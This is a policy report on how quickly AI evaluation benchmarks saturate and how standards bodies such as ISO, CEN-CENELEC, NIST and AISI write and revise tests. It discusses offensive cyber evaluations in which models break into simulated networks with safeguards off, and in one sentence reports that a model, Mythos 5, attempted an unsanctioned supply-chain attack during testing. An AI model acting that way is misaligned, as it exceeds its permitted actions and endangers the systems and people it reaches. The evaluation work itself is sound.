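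AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled roughly every eight months, using a 50% success rate instead of 80%. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gave a shorter doubling time than the earlier figure: 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step before answering. Some of the difference may come from the choice of starting date. But leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on programming tasks imply 4.2 months. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.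 AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The test that AISI uses to measure how fast models improve is close to saturated. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Once a model can reliably complete the longest tasks, the test can't show whether its limit is tasks that take a person 13 hours or 100.

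### What larger computing budgets reveal

AISI kept those results comparable over the years by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, so this limit works like a time limit in an exam. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length.

The limit makes models look much less capable than they are, though. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that frontier models could manage from about 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks in the set were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.

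For models released over the past year, apparent progress was also about 60% faster with the larger budget of 50 million tokens. If the same ratio applied to the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, it would fall to about 2.9 months. This conversion is rough because the two trends cover different periods, but it suggests that a small fixed budget makes tests seem likely to stay informative for longer than they will.

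The effect isn't limited to hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Each model got ten runs at each task and could keep submitting new answers in each run until the budget ran out. In five runs, the feedback after each answer showed whether it was right. In the other five, the feedback only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest that testers typically use.

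| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

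Scores on the two software tests rose little, probably because their usual computing budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose even with a budget more than 600 times as big. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. The FrontierMath gain is based on only 12 problems and varied a great deal between models, so its exact size is unreliable.

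McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from a large budget than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while later ones mostly kept improving. In a separate set of AISI's hacking results that the paper also used, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A standard with a fixed budget would therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last, and nobody would notice from the scores alone.

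Tools have a similar effect. In late 2024, the best software for helping a model plan and use other programs raised the average success rate on a common programming test by almost 40%. The advantage later shrank, but AISI couldn't tell whether the software had stopped mattering or the test had become too easy to show the difference.

### Two tests that did not last

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by having the player work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. At launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

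The same model, in the same month, therefore appeared either to fail almost a third of the test or to have mastered it, depending on the setup. People comparing two companies' models need the standard setup because it treats them alike, while those who want to know what a determined user could get out of GPT-6.2 Astra need the adapted one. A safety standard that required only the standard setup would have missed the 30-point difference.

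AISI's hardest hacking test fared even worse. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in an earlier network, The Last Ones. The new network has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, and experts reviewed its security. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did, Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

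GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 attempts that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. So the test went from too hard to too easy with hardly any stage in between when it could rank models by success rate.

This happened partly because AISI made a setup error that gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than it had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. Nobody knows how long the network would have lasted without the error. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a defended company. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

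The test is still somewhat useful after every model has succeeded, because testers can compare models by the cost of an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a successful attack was about $168 in computing power, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. That difference matters to a criminal who wants to attack a thousand companies.

### A rule of thumb for how long a test lasts

A simple formula links these trends to the life of a test. Suppose models can now complete tasks that take a person L hours, and the hardest tasks in a test take k × L hours. If the length that models can manage doubles every D months, then after t months it is L × 2^(t/D). Models catch up with the hardest tasks when 2^(t/D) equals k, so

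lifetime in months = D × log₂(k)

where log₂(k) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to k. If the hardest tasks are 8 times longer than models can manage now, models need three doublings to reach them. The test lasts 24 months if D is 8 and 12 months if D is 4. The table gives lifetimes in months for other values.

| Hardest tasks, compared with what models manage now (k) | D = 8 | D = 4.7 | D = 4 | D = 3 |
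|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 times | 24 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| 32 times | 40 | 24 | 20 | 15 |
| 512 times | 72 | 42 | 36 | 27 |

Making tasks harder keeps a test informative for surprisingly little extra time. For a test to last 36 months, k has to be about 23 if D is 8, but 512 if D is 4, because halving the doubling time squares the required k. If models can now manage 2-hour tasks, a k of 23 means tasks that take an expert a little over a working week, and a k of 512 means tasks that take about six months of full-time work. If we start instead from the 14 hours that AISI measured at the larger budget, a k of 512 means tasks of almost three and a half years, which is longer than the test is supposed to last. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, none of which takes more than 12 hours, so timing experts on six-month tasks seems unrealistic.

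Longer tasks also take more tokens to run. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Tasks 23 times as long would need about 9 to 23 times as many tokens, and tasks 512 times as long about 79 to 512 times as many. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a task that would take a person about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

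The formula assumes that progress continues at a steady pace and that human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for a model. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. The formula also assumes that testers keep the same token budget and success rate, and that no tasks leak. A leak or a larger budget would make the test stop being informative sooner.

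The formula does badly when checked against AISI's own exercises, the longest of which takes 12 hours. At 2.5 million tokens, frontier models manage about 2 hours, so k is 6 and the formula gives the test about 12 more months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. At 50 million tokens, they manage 14 hours, so by the formula the test's life is already over. But Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks every time even at the smaller budget. The formula overestimated the test's life there by about a year, probably because six long tasks are too few to establish a trend and because models sometimes fail a short task after passing a long one. It is better for deciding when to start work on a replacement than for guaranteeing how long a test will last.

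The time spent building a test reduces the time it stays informative once in use. If D is 4.7 months, the length of task that models can manage slightly more than doubles during the five months it took to build a network like Zero Energy. Tasks that were 8 times too long when the designers started would be less than 4 times too long on the first day of use, and about 9 of the 14 months in the table would remain. Any months that a committee then spends approving the test would reduce the remaining time further.

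But a test lasts longer for models behind the frontier. If a model is g months behind the best ones, it reaches the hardest tasks g months later, so the lifetime becomes D × log₂(k) + g. Downloadable models are four to seven months behind, so a test that lasts 14 months for the frontier lasts 18 to 21 months for them. In July 2026 the British and American agencies still used The Last Ones to examine Kimi K3, three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed it. In another part of that assessment, NIST gave the model 41 chances to turn a software flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the leading models succeeded about 20 times on average.

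A saturated test can also still show whether a model has a particular ability. A model that completes The Last Ones can take over a small, weakly defended network, even if many other models can too. If a regulator is worried about that ability, the test remains useful for each new product or downloadable model until nearly all of them pass. Published standards also looked most attractive for this kind of testing.

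### Which parts of a standard last

The tasks in a standard become outdated fastest, followed closely by the thresholds, especially those that compare models with people. Experts with doctorates score 38% on open-ended biology questions written by AISI, and models passed that level in early 2024. Later that year, models passed the experts' 48% on a similar chemistry test. A rule requiring extra safeguards for any model better than such an expert would by now cover every leading model. Somebody would have to decide whether those models have been dangerous since 2024 or the threshold was in the wrong place.

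Statistical methods, by contrast, hardly age. When a model succeeds in 12 of 12 runs, its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation will be just as correct for a model built in 2030. Statistical methods also help avoid reading too much into small differences. In AISI's tests of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, which makes Mythos Preview look twice as good. But if both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. A standard could require enough runs to tell whether two models really differ, and that rule would never need to change.

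Rules about sampling and reporting should last nearly as long. A standard can specify how to choose tasks from a larger pool, and can require testers to report the exact version of the model, the tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. The exact version matters even between releases, since AISI got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first.

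The writers of a standard can replace a part that goes out of date quickly with one that doesn't. For example, instead of setting a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which goes out of date within a year or so, they can require testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, and to publish the score at each budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results in roughly this way, as does Noam Brown in the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. This is expensive, because 50 million tokens can cost twenty times as much as 2.5 million. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs and to identify the smallest budget that is still informative. For now, the sensible compromise is to test at a small budget that stays the same from year to year, so that results can be compared, and at the largest budget the tester can afford, to judge danger.

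Security practices go out of date at a moderate rate. The principles of isolating a test and monitoring it in real time should last for years, but particular settings can become unsafe, as open internet access did at AISI.

All this suggests splitting a standard into two parts. The rules for sampling, statistics, reporting and security could stay in place for several years, while experts replaced the tasks, budgets and thresholds much more often. The agency would then not have to revise the whole standard each time a practice network became too easy for models.

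### Published and held-out tests

Whether to publish the tasks as well is a harder choice. Publishing them lets anyone copy the test and check it for mistakes. *AI Agents That Matter* found "pervasive shortcomings" in how well others could reproduce results on two public tests, WebArena and HumanEval. Outsiders could hardly have done that work on secret tests.

The case for keeping some test tasks secret is that scores on them are more likely to measure real ability, but this depends on which tasks the testers hold out. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that the right kind of held-out task depends on how general an AI agent is supposed to be. Suppose a hacking standard uses ten practice networks that all have the same kind of weakness, and the testers hide three. The hidden networks would expose a model that had memorised the other seven, but not one that its developer had trained heavily on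 that single weakness and that might be unable to exploit any other. To detect the second model, the testers would have to hide a network with a different kind of weakness.

Using both published and held-out tasks lets an agency measure leakage. If a model scores 90% on the published tasks and 70% on held-out tasks of the same difficulty, some of the 20-point gap is probably due to leakage or to optimising for the test. But with 70 published tasks and 30 held-out ones, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 18 points, so a 20-point gap would only just exceed what chance could explain. To detect a 10-point effect, the agency would need several times as many held-out tasks, and each takes expert time to write.

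Secret tasks also become less informative with use. A developer that runs the test on its own computers may keep a record of the questions. Even if it doesn't, it can try several versions of a model and release the one with the best score, which slowly fits the model to questions that nobody at the company has read. The more laboratories share the secret, the faster this happens. A public body could slow this by keeping the tasks on its own server and letting accredited laboratories connect their models to it, as NIST already does for testing encryption algorithms. It would then have to persuade developers to let an unreleased model exchange messages with a government computer.

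Rotating the tasks is probably the best arrangement. Testers would use new tasks in secret for a few months and publish them once frontier models could complete them. Outsiders could then check the old tasks for mistakes, and anyone could use them to test cheaper models, which would still find them hard enough. Leakage would gradually spoil the tasks for those models too, but by then testers would have published more. This works only for tasks that eventually become safe to publish, which rules out questions about making a pathogen.

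None of this protects a test from saturation. Zero Energy had no published answers and no planted route, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's shorter exercises are also close to their limit, even though AISI controls the testing entirely. A central agency's tests therefore become outdated like everyone else's, but the agency can keep its tasks out of training data for longer and replace an outdated test without asking other governments to agree. It still has to build the replacement, and models improved so quickly during the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy that the test was obsolete by the time it was ready.

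## How quickly standards can be written and revised

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and could use it without anyone else's agreement. A shared standard takes longer because the people who will rely on it want a say in its contents. How much longer depends on how many of them there are and how much legal weight the standard will carry.

### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

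The main route to a worldwide standard runs through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a subcommittee on AI. Both are private bodies made up of national delegations with equal votes. A standard normally goes through six stages:

1. A member proposes the standard, and the committee's member countries vote on the idea for up to 12 weeks. Four or five of them must also promise to supply experts, which weeds out projects that nobody would work on.
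2. The experts write a working draft. This stage has no fixed length and can easily take a year.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft, usually for eight weeks, and the experts revise it. They may repeat this until they reach consensus, which means that no important group still objects to a substantial point. Unanimity isn't necessary.
4. All member countries can vote on the revised draft for 12 weeks, sometimes after several weeks of translation. The long vote gives each national body time to consult companies, regulators and consumer groups at home. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
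5. The members take a final eight-week vote on the finished text. They can skip it if the previous vote led to no technical changes.
6. ISO edits and publishes the standard.

ISO committees can choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months, and about three years is typical. The fixed periods for voting and comment alone add up to 40 weeks, or roughly nine months. A hacking test might stay informative for 14 months by the previous section's rule of thumb. If experts took five months to build it and voting and comment took nine, it would stop being informative in about the month ISO published it, even if no country asked for a change.

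ISO also publishes a quicker type of document, the publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority of the committee and skips the long vote. It lapses after three years unless the committee renews it, which it can do once. This type of document would suit AI better, though three years is still a long time for a hacking test.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that the committee does not set its own agenda. It acts on proposals from its members, so nobody has the job of noticing that a test has become too easy. The paper rates a worldwide membership like ISO's high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise. It rates a small group of like-minded governments low on legitimacy but high on the other two, and considers that group the best place to set safety thresholds for frontier models. These ratings are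 judgements rather than measurements, but consulting more countries would probably take a committee longer.

### Europe's late standards for the AI Act

The European Union (EU) made its AI law depend on standards that did not yet exist. The AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. The European Commission has told the EU's ombudsman that it requests these from recognised European standards bodies, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, the authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, such as what counts as an "appropriate" level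 of accuracy.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to write the standards, and their joint committee JTC 21 did the drafting. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the committee missed two deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the duties themselves.

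| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission moves the missed deadline to August 2025, which the committee also misses |
| 30 October 2025 | The first draft standard, EN 18286, goes out for public enquiry |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
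| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

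Digital Policy Alert lists the dates when CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 and when it took effect. The standard took effect 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. The committee was still working on the other standards in October 2026.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, including how the company documents and controls its work. So it also isn't the kind of standard Warner was asking for, which would describe how to test a system.

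Most of the delay came before any country voted. The draft reached public enquiry 29 months after the request, and the remaining steps took less than a year. The enquiry ran for 12 weeks, until 22 January 2026, according to Lumenova AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Commission's decision took effect three months after adoption. Shorter votes would have saved a few months at most. The committee also had to begin drafting before it knew what the law would require, because the law's final text came out 14 months after the request.

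The EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products suggest that the AI committee was not unusually slow once it had a finished law to work from. The EU adopted those rules, the Cyber Resilience Act, in October 2024, and the first standard supporting them came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. In both cases, the first standard came about two years after the law.

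The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement both to late standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules, so the original date might have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time. The postponement entered into force only six days before most of the duties were due to begin.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council of national governments chose fixed dates instead. Their choice was probably wise, because tying the duties to the standards would have given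 companies with experts on the committee a reason to work slowly.

But fixed dates do not make a committee write faster. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That time is already short for the standards. If another standard takes as long as EN 18286 did to get from enquiry to legal effect, it must go out for enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be ready for the first new date. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" instead, but it would then need the technical expertise it turned to the standards bodies for.

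### A code of practice in about a year

For general-purpose models, including all frontier models, the EU organised a voluntary code of practice, which was quicker than waiting for a formal standard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described the consultation as under way in September 2024. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that the final version came out in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. The code still missed its legal deadline by about ten weeks, but it was ready before the duties it explains began in August 2025.

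The code was faster to produce partly because it has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to show how they meet their obligations, but the authorities don't have to presume that those developers comply. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

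Writing the code quickly also left questions about its meaning unresolved. One of its commitments requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still addressing how developers should interpret that commitment. The report examines the wording, related law and practice in other dangerous industries, then gives developers a checklist. It concentrates on the rule that divides responsibility into four roles because it found that this rule most needed clarification.

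A code published early, with its checklist added later, is still more useful than a complete one published after three years. Test methods need to be more precise, though. Companies can divide responsibility in different ways and still be well run, but laboratories that interpret "enough computing power" differently will get different scores for the same model.

### Guidance, first drafts and testing services

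NIST can publish guidance without a vote. Its staff write a draft, invite public comments and revise it. Early in 2026 they released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a language model questions or tasks and scores the results. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the scores. Most of that advice should stay valid when the benchmarks are out of date. But it is voluntary, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

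NIST's "zero drafts" project tries to speed up the formal process instead. NIST collects suggestions, writes a preliminary version of a standard and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The European committee took 29 months to get its first draft to enquiry, so starting with a good text could save a lot of time. A ready-made draft solves the problem if committees are slow because members lack time to write, but members who disagree about what the standard should require will rewrite it.

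A testing service can change its tests faster than any of these. In the AI Technology Evaluation, the platform Kelley describes, NIST supplies the data and grades models on it in selected areas. NIST could replace a set of questions as soon as it became too easy for models, without consulting other countries. But only NIST holds the data, so nobody else can run the tests, and this is a form of central testing.

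The technical best practice that the AI Security Institute (AISI) outlined in October 2026 is still a plan, so nobody knows how long it will take to write. AISI has published individual methods quickly before, including principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and a protocol for elicitation experiments that July. It could release each one as soon as its staff were satisfied, but other testers have no obligation to use them.

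| Route | Time | Who takes part | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | 18 to 36 months | National delegations and their experts | Voluntary unless a law refers to it |
| EU harmonised standard | 41 months for the first one on AI | National standards bodies, with a final decision by the Commission | Authorities presume that users comply |
| EU code of practice | About a year | Independent experts, with comments from nearly a thousand others | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption |
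| NIST guidance | Probably months | NIST staff, with public comments | Voluntary |
| NIST testing platform | New data whenever NIST has them | NIST and the developers whose models it grades | A score without legal effect |
| AISI best practice | Not yet known | AISI, developers and others | Voluntary, but may feed into formal standards |

The slower routes consult more people and can produce standards with more legal weight. Their slowness is partly a political choice. Legislators could let a small expert body write binding tests in a few months, but they are reluctant because a binding test can keep a product off the market, and the companies and countries affected want a vote on it.

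### What keeping pace requires

The previous section suggested keeping the rules for sampling, statistics and reporting stable while experts replace the tasks. The AI Act is already structured this way, with lasting requirements in the law and technical detail in standards that the EU can replace. Writing those standards was still slow, because each new one needs a committee, a vote and a decision by the Commission. Splitting a standard therefore helps only if the part that changes has its own quick approval. Countries could vote once on the procedure and on which body may change the tasks, then let that body change them without further votes. NIST's encryption programme shows that this can work, since its server exchanges test questions with laboratories without anyone rewriting the standard. But experts would find it much harder to agree that two tests are equally difficult in hacking than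 in encryption.

Expiry dates stop people from relying on a test after it has become too easy. ISO's quick specifications and encryption certificates both have them. The lifetimes in the previous section suggest that a hacking test should expire after about a year, much sooner than either. But replacements can come too slowly, as they did for Europe's medical device certificates, and lawmakers had to extend that deadline. An AI standard could avoid this by specifying what happens if no replacement is ready. Laboratories could keep running the old test to compare models, but a reassuring result would no longer count in a developer's favour. A worrying result would still count, because a model that can break into a network is dangerous however old the test is.

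An expiry date is a guess about how fast models will improve, so a standard also needs a revision rule that depends on what they can do. ISO's usual five-year interval is far too long for that. A simple alternative would be to begin work when a model passes half the tasks. That would have failed with Zero Energy, which went from too hard to too easy almost at once. Work has to begin earlier, when the test's remaining life is about as long as it takes to produce a new one. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, the point at which to begin depends heavily on the route:

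- With a replacement time of five months, work must begin when the hardest tasks are about twice as long as models can manage.
- With 14 months, enough to build a test and get it through ISO's votes, it must begin when they are about eight times as long.
- With the 41 months that EN 18286 took, it must begin when they are more than 400 times as long.

Nobody is likely to build a test with tasks 400 times too hard for current models, so a committee on that schedule would always be late. Even a committee on the five-month schedule would have needed luck with Zero Energy, because the setup error made the network easier than AISI intended. It would be sensible for whoever maintains the test to keep a spare ready.

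Someone also has to run the newest models often enough to notice when a test has become too easy. Committees depend largely on experts lent by their employers, which works for writing a document every few years but not for constant testing. Constant testing needs a permanent staff with money and access to models, and neither Britain's AISI nor America's CAISI reliably had both in 2026. AISI had the money but lost early access in September. If it had been maintaining a shared hacking test then, it could not have checked before launch whether the test was too easy for that month's new models. CAISI had agreements with five leading American developers but only $10 million a year. An organization maintaining a test for released products could manage with money and no early access, since it can use those models like any other customer.

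Finally, accidents reveal faults that scheduled reviews miss. After its accident in late July 2026, AISI published a report in August and described its security changes on 1 October. On 23 October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. This took about three months, whereas ISO's votes alone would have taken nine. However, AISI was investigating its own accident and chose to publish. A private laboratory that feared losing customers might not report an accident, so a shared standard should require testers to report accidents to the standard's maintainer. The maintainer could then send every laboratory an urgent security notice without waiting for the next revision.

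### The costs of frequent revision

Small companies have the most trouble with rules that keep changing. If each revision took one employee four weeks to read, compare with the old version and put into practice, six revisions a year would take 24 weeks, or about half of a full-time job. That is about 5% of the working time at a company with ten employees, but a negligible share at one with 5,000. A small company might also have to buy each new version, because ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards.

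To reduce this burden, the European Parliament and Council extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. Replacing only the tasks would also help. The laboratory would have to learn the new test, but a small company that builds a hiring tool could keep its own procedures. The company would still pay some of the cost of this through the prices the laboratory charges.

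Frequent revision also makes it harder for a company to know whether its product is legal. A system that passes in March could fail a new test in September without having changed. The AI Act protects companies from a similar problem when its high-risk duties begin. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption is reasonable for a machine that has worked safely for years, but for a model that can help criminals, it would leave the versions with the oldest safeguards on the market and give the developer a reason not to improve them. Letting each test result stand until its expiry date would give companies some certainty without exempting old models indefinitely.

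Postponing the August 2026 deadline put companies that had prepared for it at a disadvantage, because they spent money earlier than competitors that waited. If legislators postpone deadlines often, companies will learn to wait.

Frequent meetings favour organisations that can afford to attend them all. A large developer can assign someone to a committee full-time, but a consumer group or a start-up usually can't. Still, ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. People outside the committee have had little chance to find out who argued for what. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that JTC 21 published neither its minutes nor a list of participants. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025),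 the Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to a mandatory code of conduct.

According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission told the complainant that committee members share the minutes and the list among themselves. It cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not releasing the minutes more widely. The ombudsman still considered the issue significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November.

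Publishing minutes would help groups that can't attend meetings, but written consultation would help them more. A maintainer that changed its tests every few months could publish each proposed change with its reasons and accept comments for two weeks. Secret tasks would have to be excluded, but outsiders could still comment on the scoring rules, computing budgets and thresholds, which they have most reason to dispute.

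## Whether governments and companies adopt the same standard and get the same results

Frequent revision of a test is worthwhile only if other people use the new version and get the same scores from it. If only its authors run the test, they still have to do all the testing. If different laboratories run it and get different results, a developer can quote whichever result it likes best.

### AISI's free testing software

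The most widely shared tool so far is Inspect, which AISI released in May 2024 for anyone to use and change. A tester gives it a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to a model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, records what the model writes and does, and calculates the score. A laboratory can change the model or the tasks without changing the rest.

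The OECD catalogue entry *Inspect* lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments as the software's intended users, and all four groups seem to have taken an interest. The AI Security Institute says more than 50 contributors, including other governments' institutes and frontier developers, had added to the code by the end of 2024. In 2026 the institute also published an Engineering Playbook on how it runs its tests, hoping to help others do the same.

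Two laboratories can use the same testing software, such as Inspect, and still reach different conclusions about a model. One might test it on ten easy practice networks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and call it dangerous if it breaks into one. The other might use ten hard networks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and call it dangerous only if it breaks into five. Both would be using Inspect correctly. Shared software mostly helps afterwards, because the laboratories can compare their records and find out why they disagree.

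### What ten governments have agreed

Governments discuss common methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Governments that disagree about regulation can probably work together most easily on measurement.

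UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the members published in February 2026. Most are hard to argue with. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

The five questions they left open matter more for a shared standard:

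- Should testers start from a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm?
- What should they do first when money and time are short?
- Which details should they publish, and which should they withhold?
- How far may a test report depart from a common template?
- How should they test a whole product, as opposed to the model inside it?

Members took up three of these in papers they presented around a July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole products. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold material such as biological test questions and successful jailbreaks. France advised testers with little money to first identify the decision the result will inform, and to begin with light tests.

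The members also completed the network's first guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers existing tests that software can mark, which new testers are likely to run first. It leaves out red teaming, AI agents, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results. That excludes most of AISI's frontier work and means members have not agreed on any thresholds. They plan to work on agents next.

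The members' advice includes trying out prompts and settings on one part of a test and reporting results only from another part, typically 20–30% of the questions. This works well for a test with thousands of questions, but Cybench, the hacking test, has only 40 tasks, so a tester who followed the rule would report results from 8 to 12 of them. A model that solved 6 of 12 could have a true success rate from about 25% to 75%. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, and a standard for hacking tests would need a different rule.

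They also agreed that everyone should score answers the same way. But they let testers choose different prompts and settings depending on whether the goal is to compare models or to find out the most a model can do. That advice is sensible for a single tester, but two testers who follow it can get quite different results.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary call

The American framework for reviewing frontier models before release is even less useful to outsiders, because the White House finalised it in August 2026 without publishing it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while US allies were among those still waiting to see the rules. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art",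 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The thresholds and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access are also secret, and smaller developers have complained, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). President Trump's June order had already allowed officials to classify the benchmarking process. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

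There are good reasons to hide some of the test questions, but the administration could still have published the scoring rules, computing budgets and reporting requirements. Because it didn't, a laboratory in London or Tokyo can't apply the American method for deciding which models need special treatment, and a company that passes can't show another government what it passed. The framework also leaves out open models, which include the leading Chinese ones. The United States does share more general methods, such as those in NIST's draft AI 800-2, on which the network based much of its guidance.

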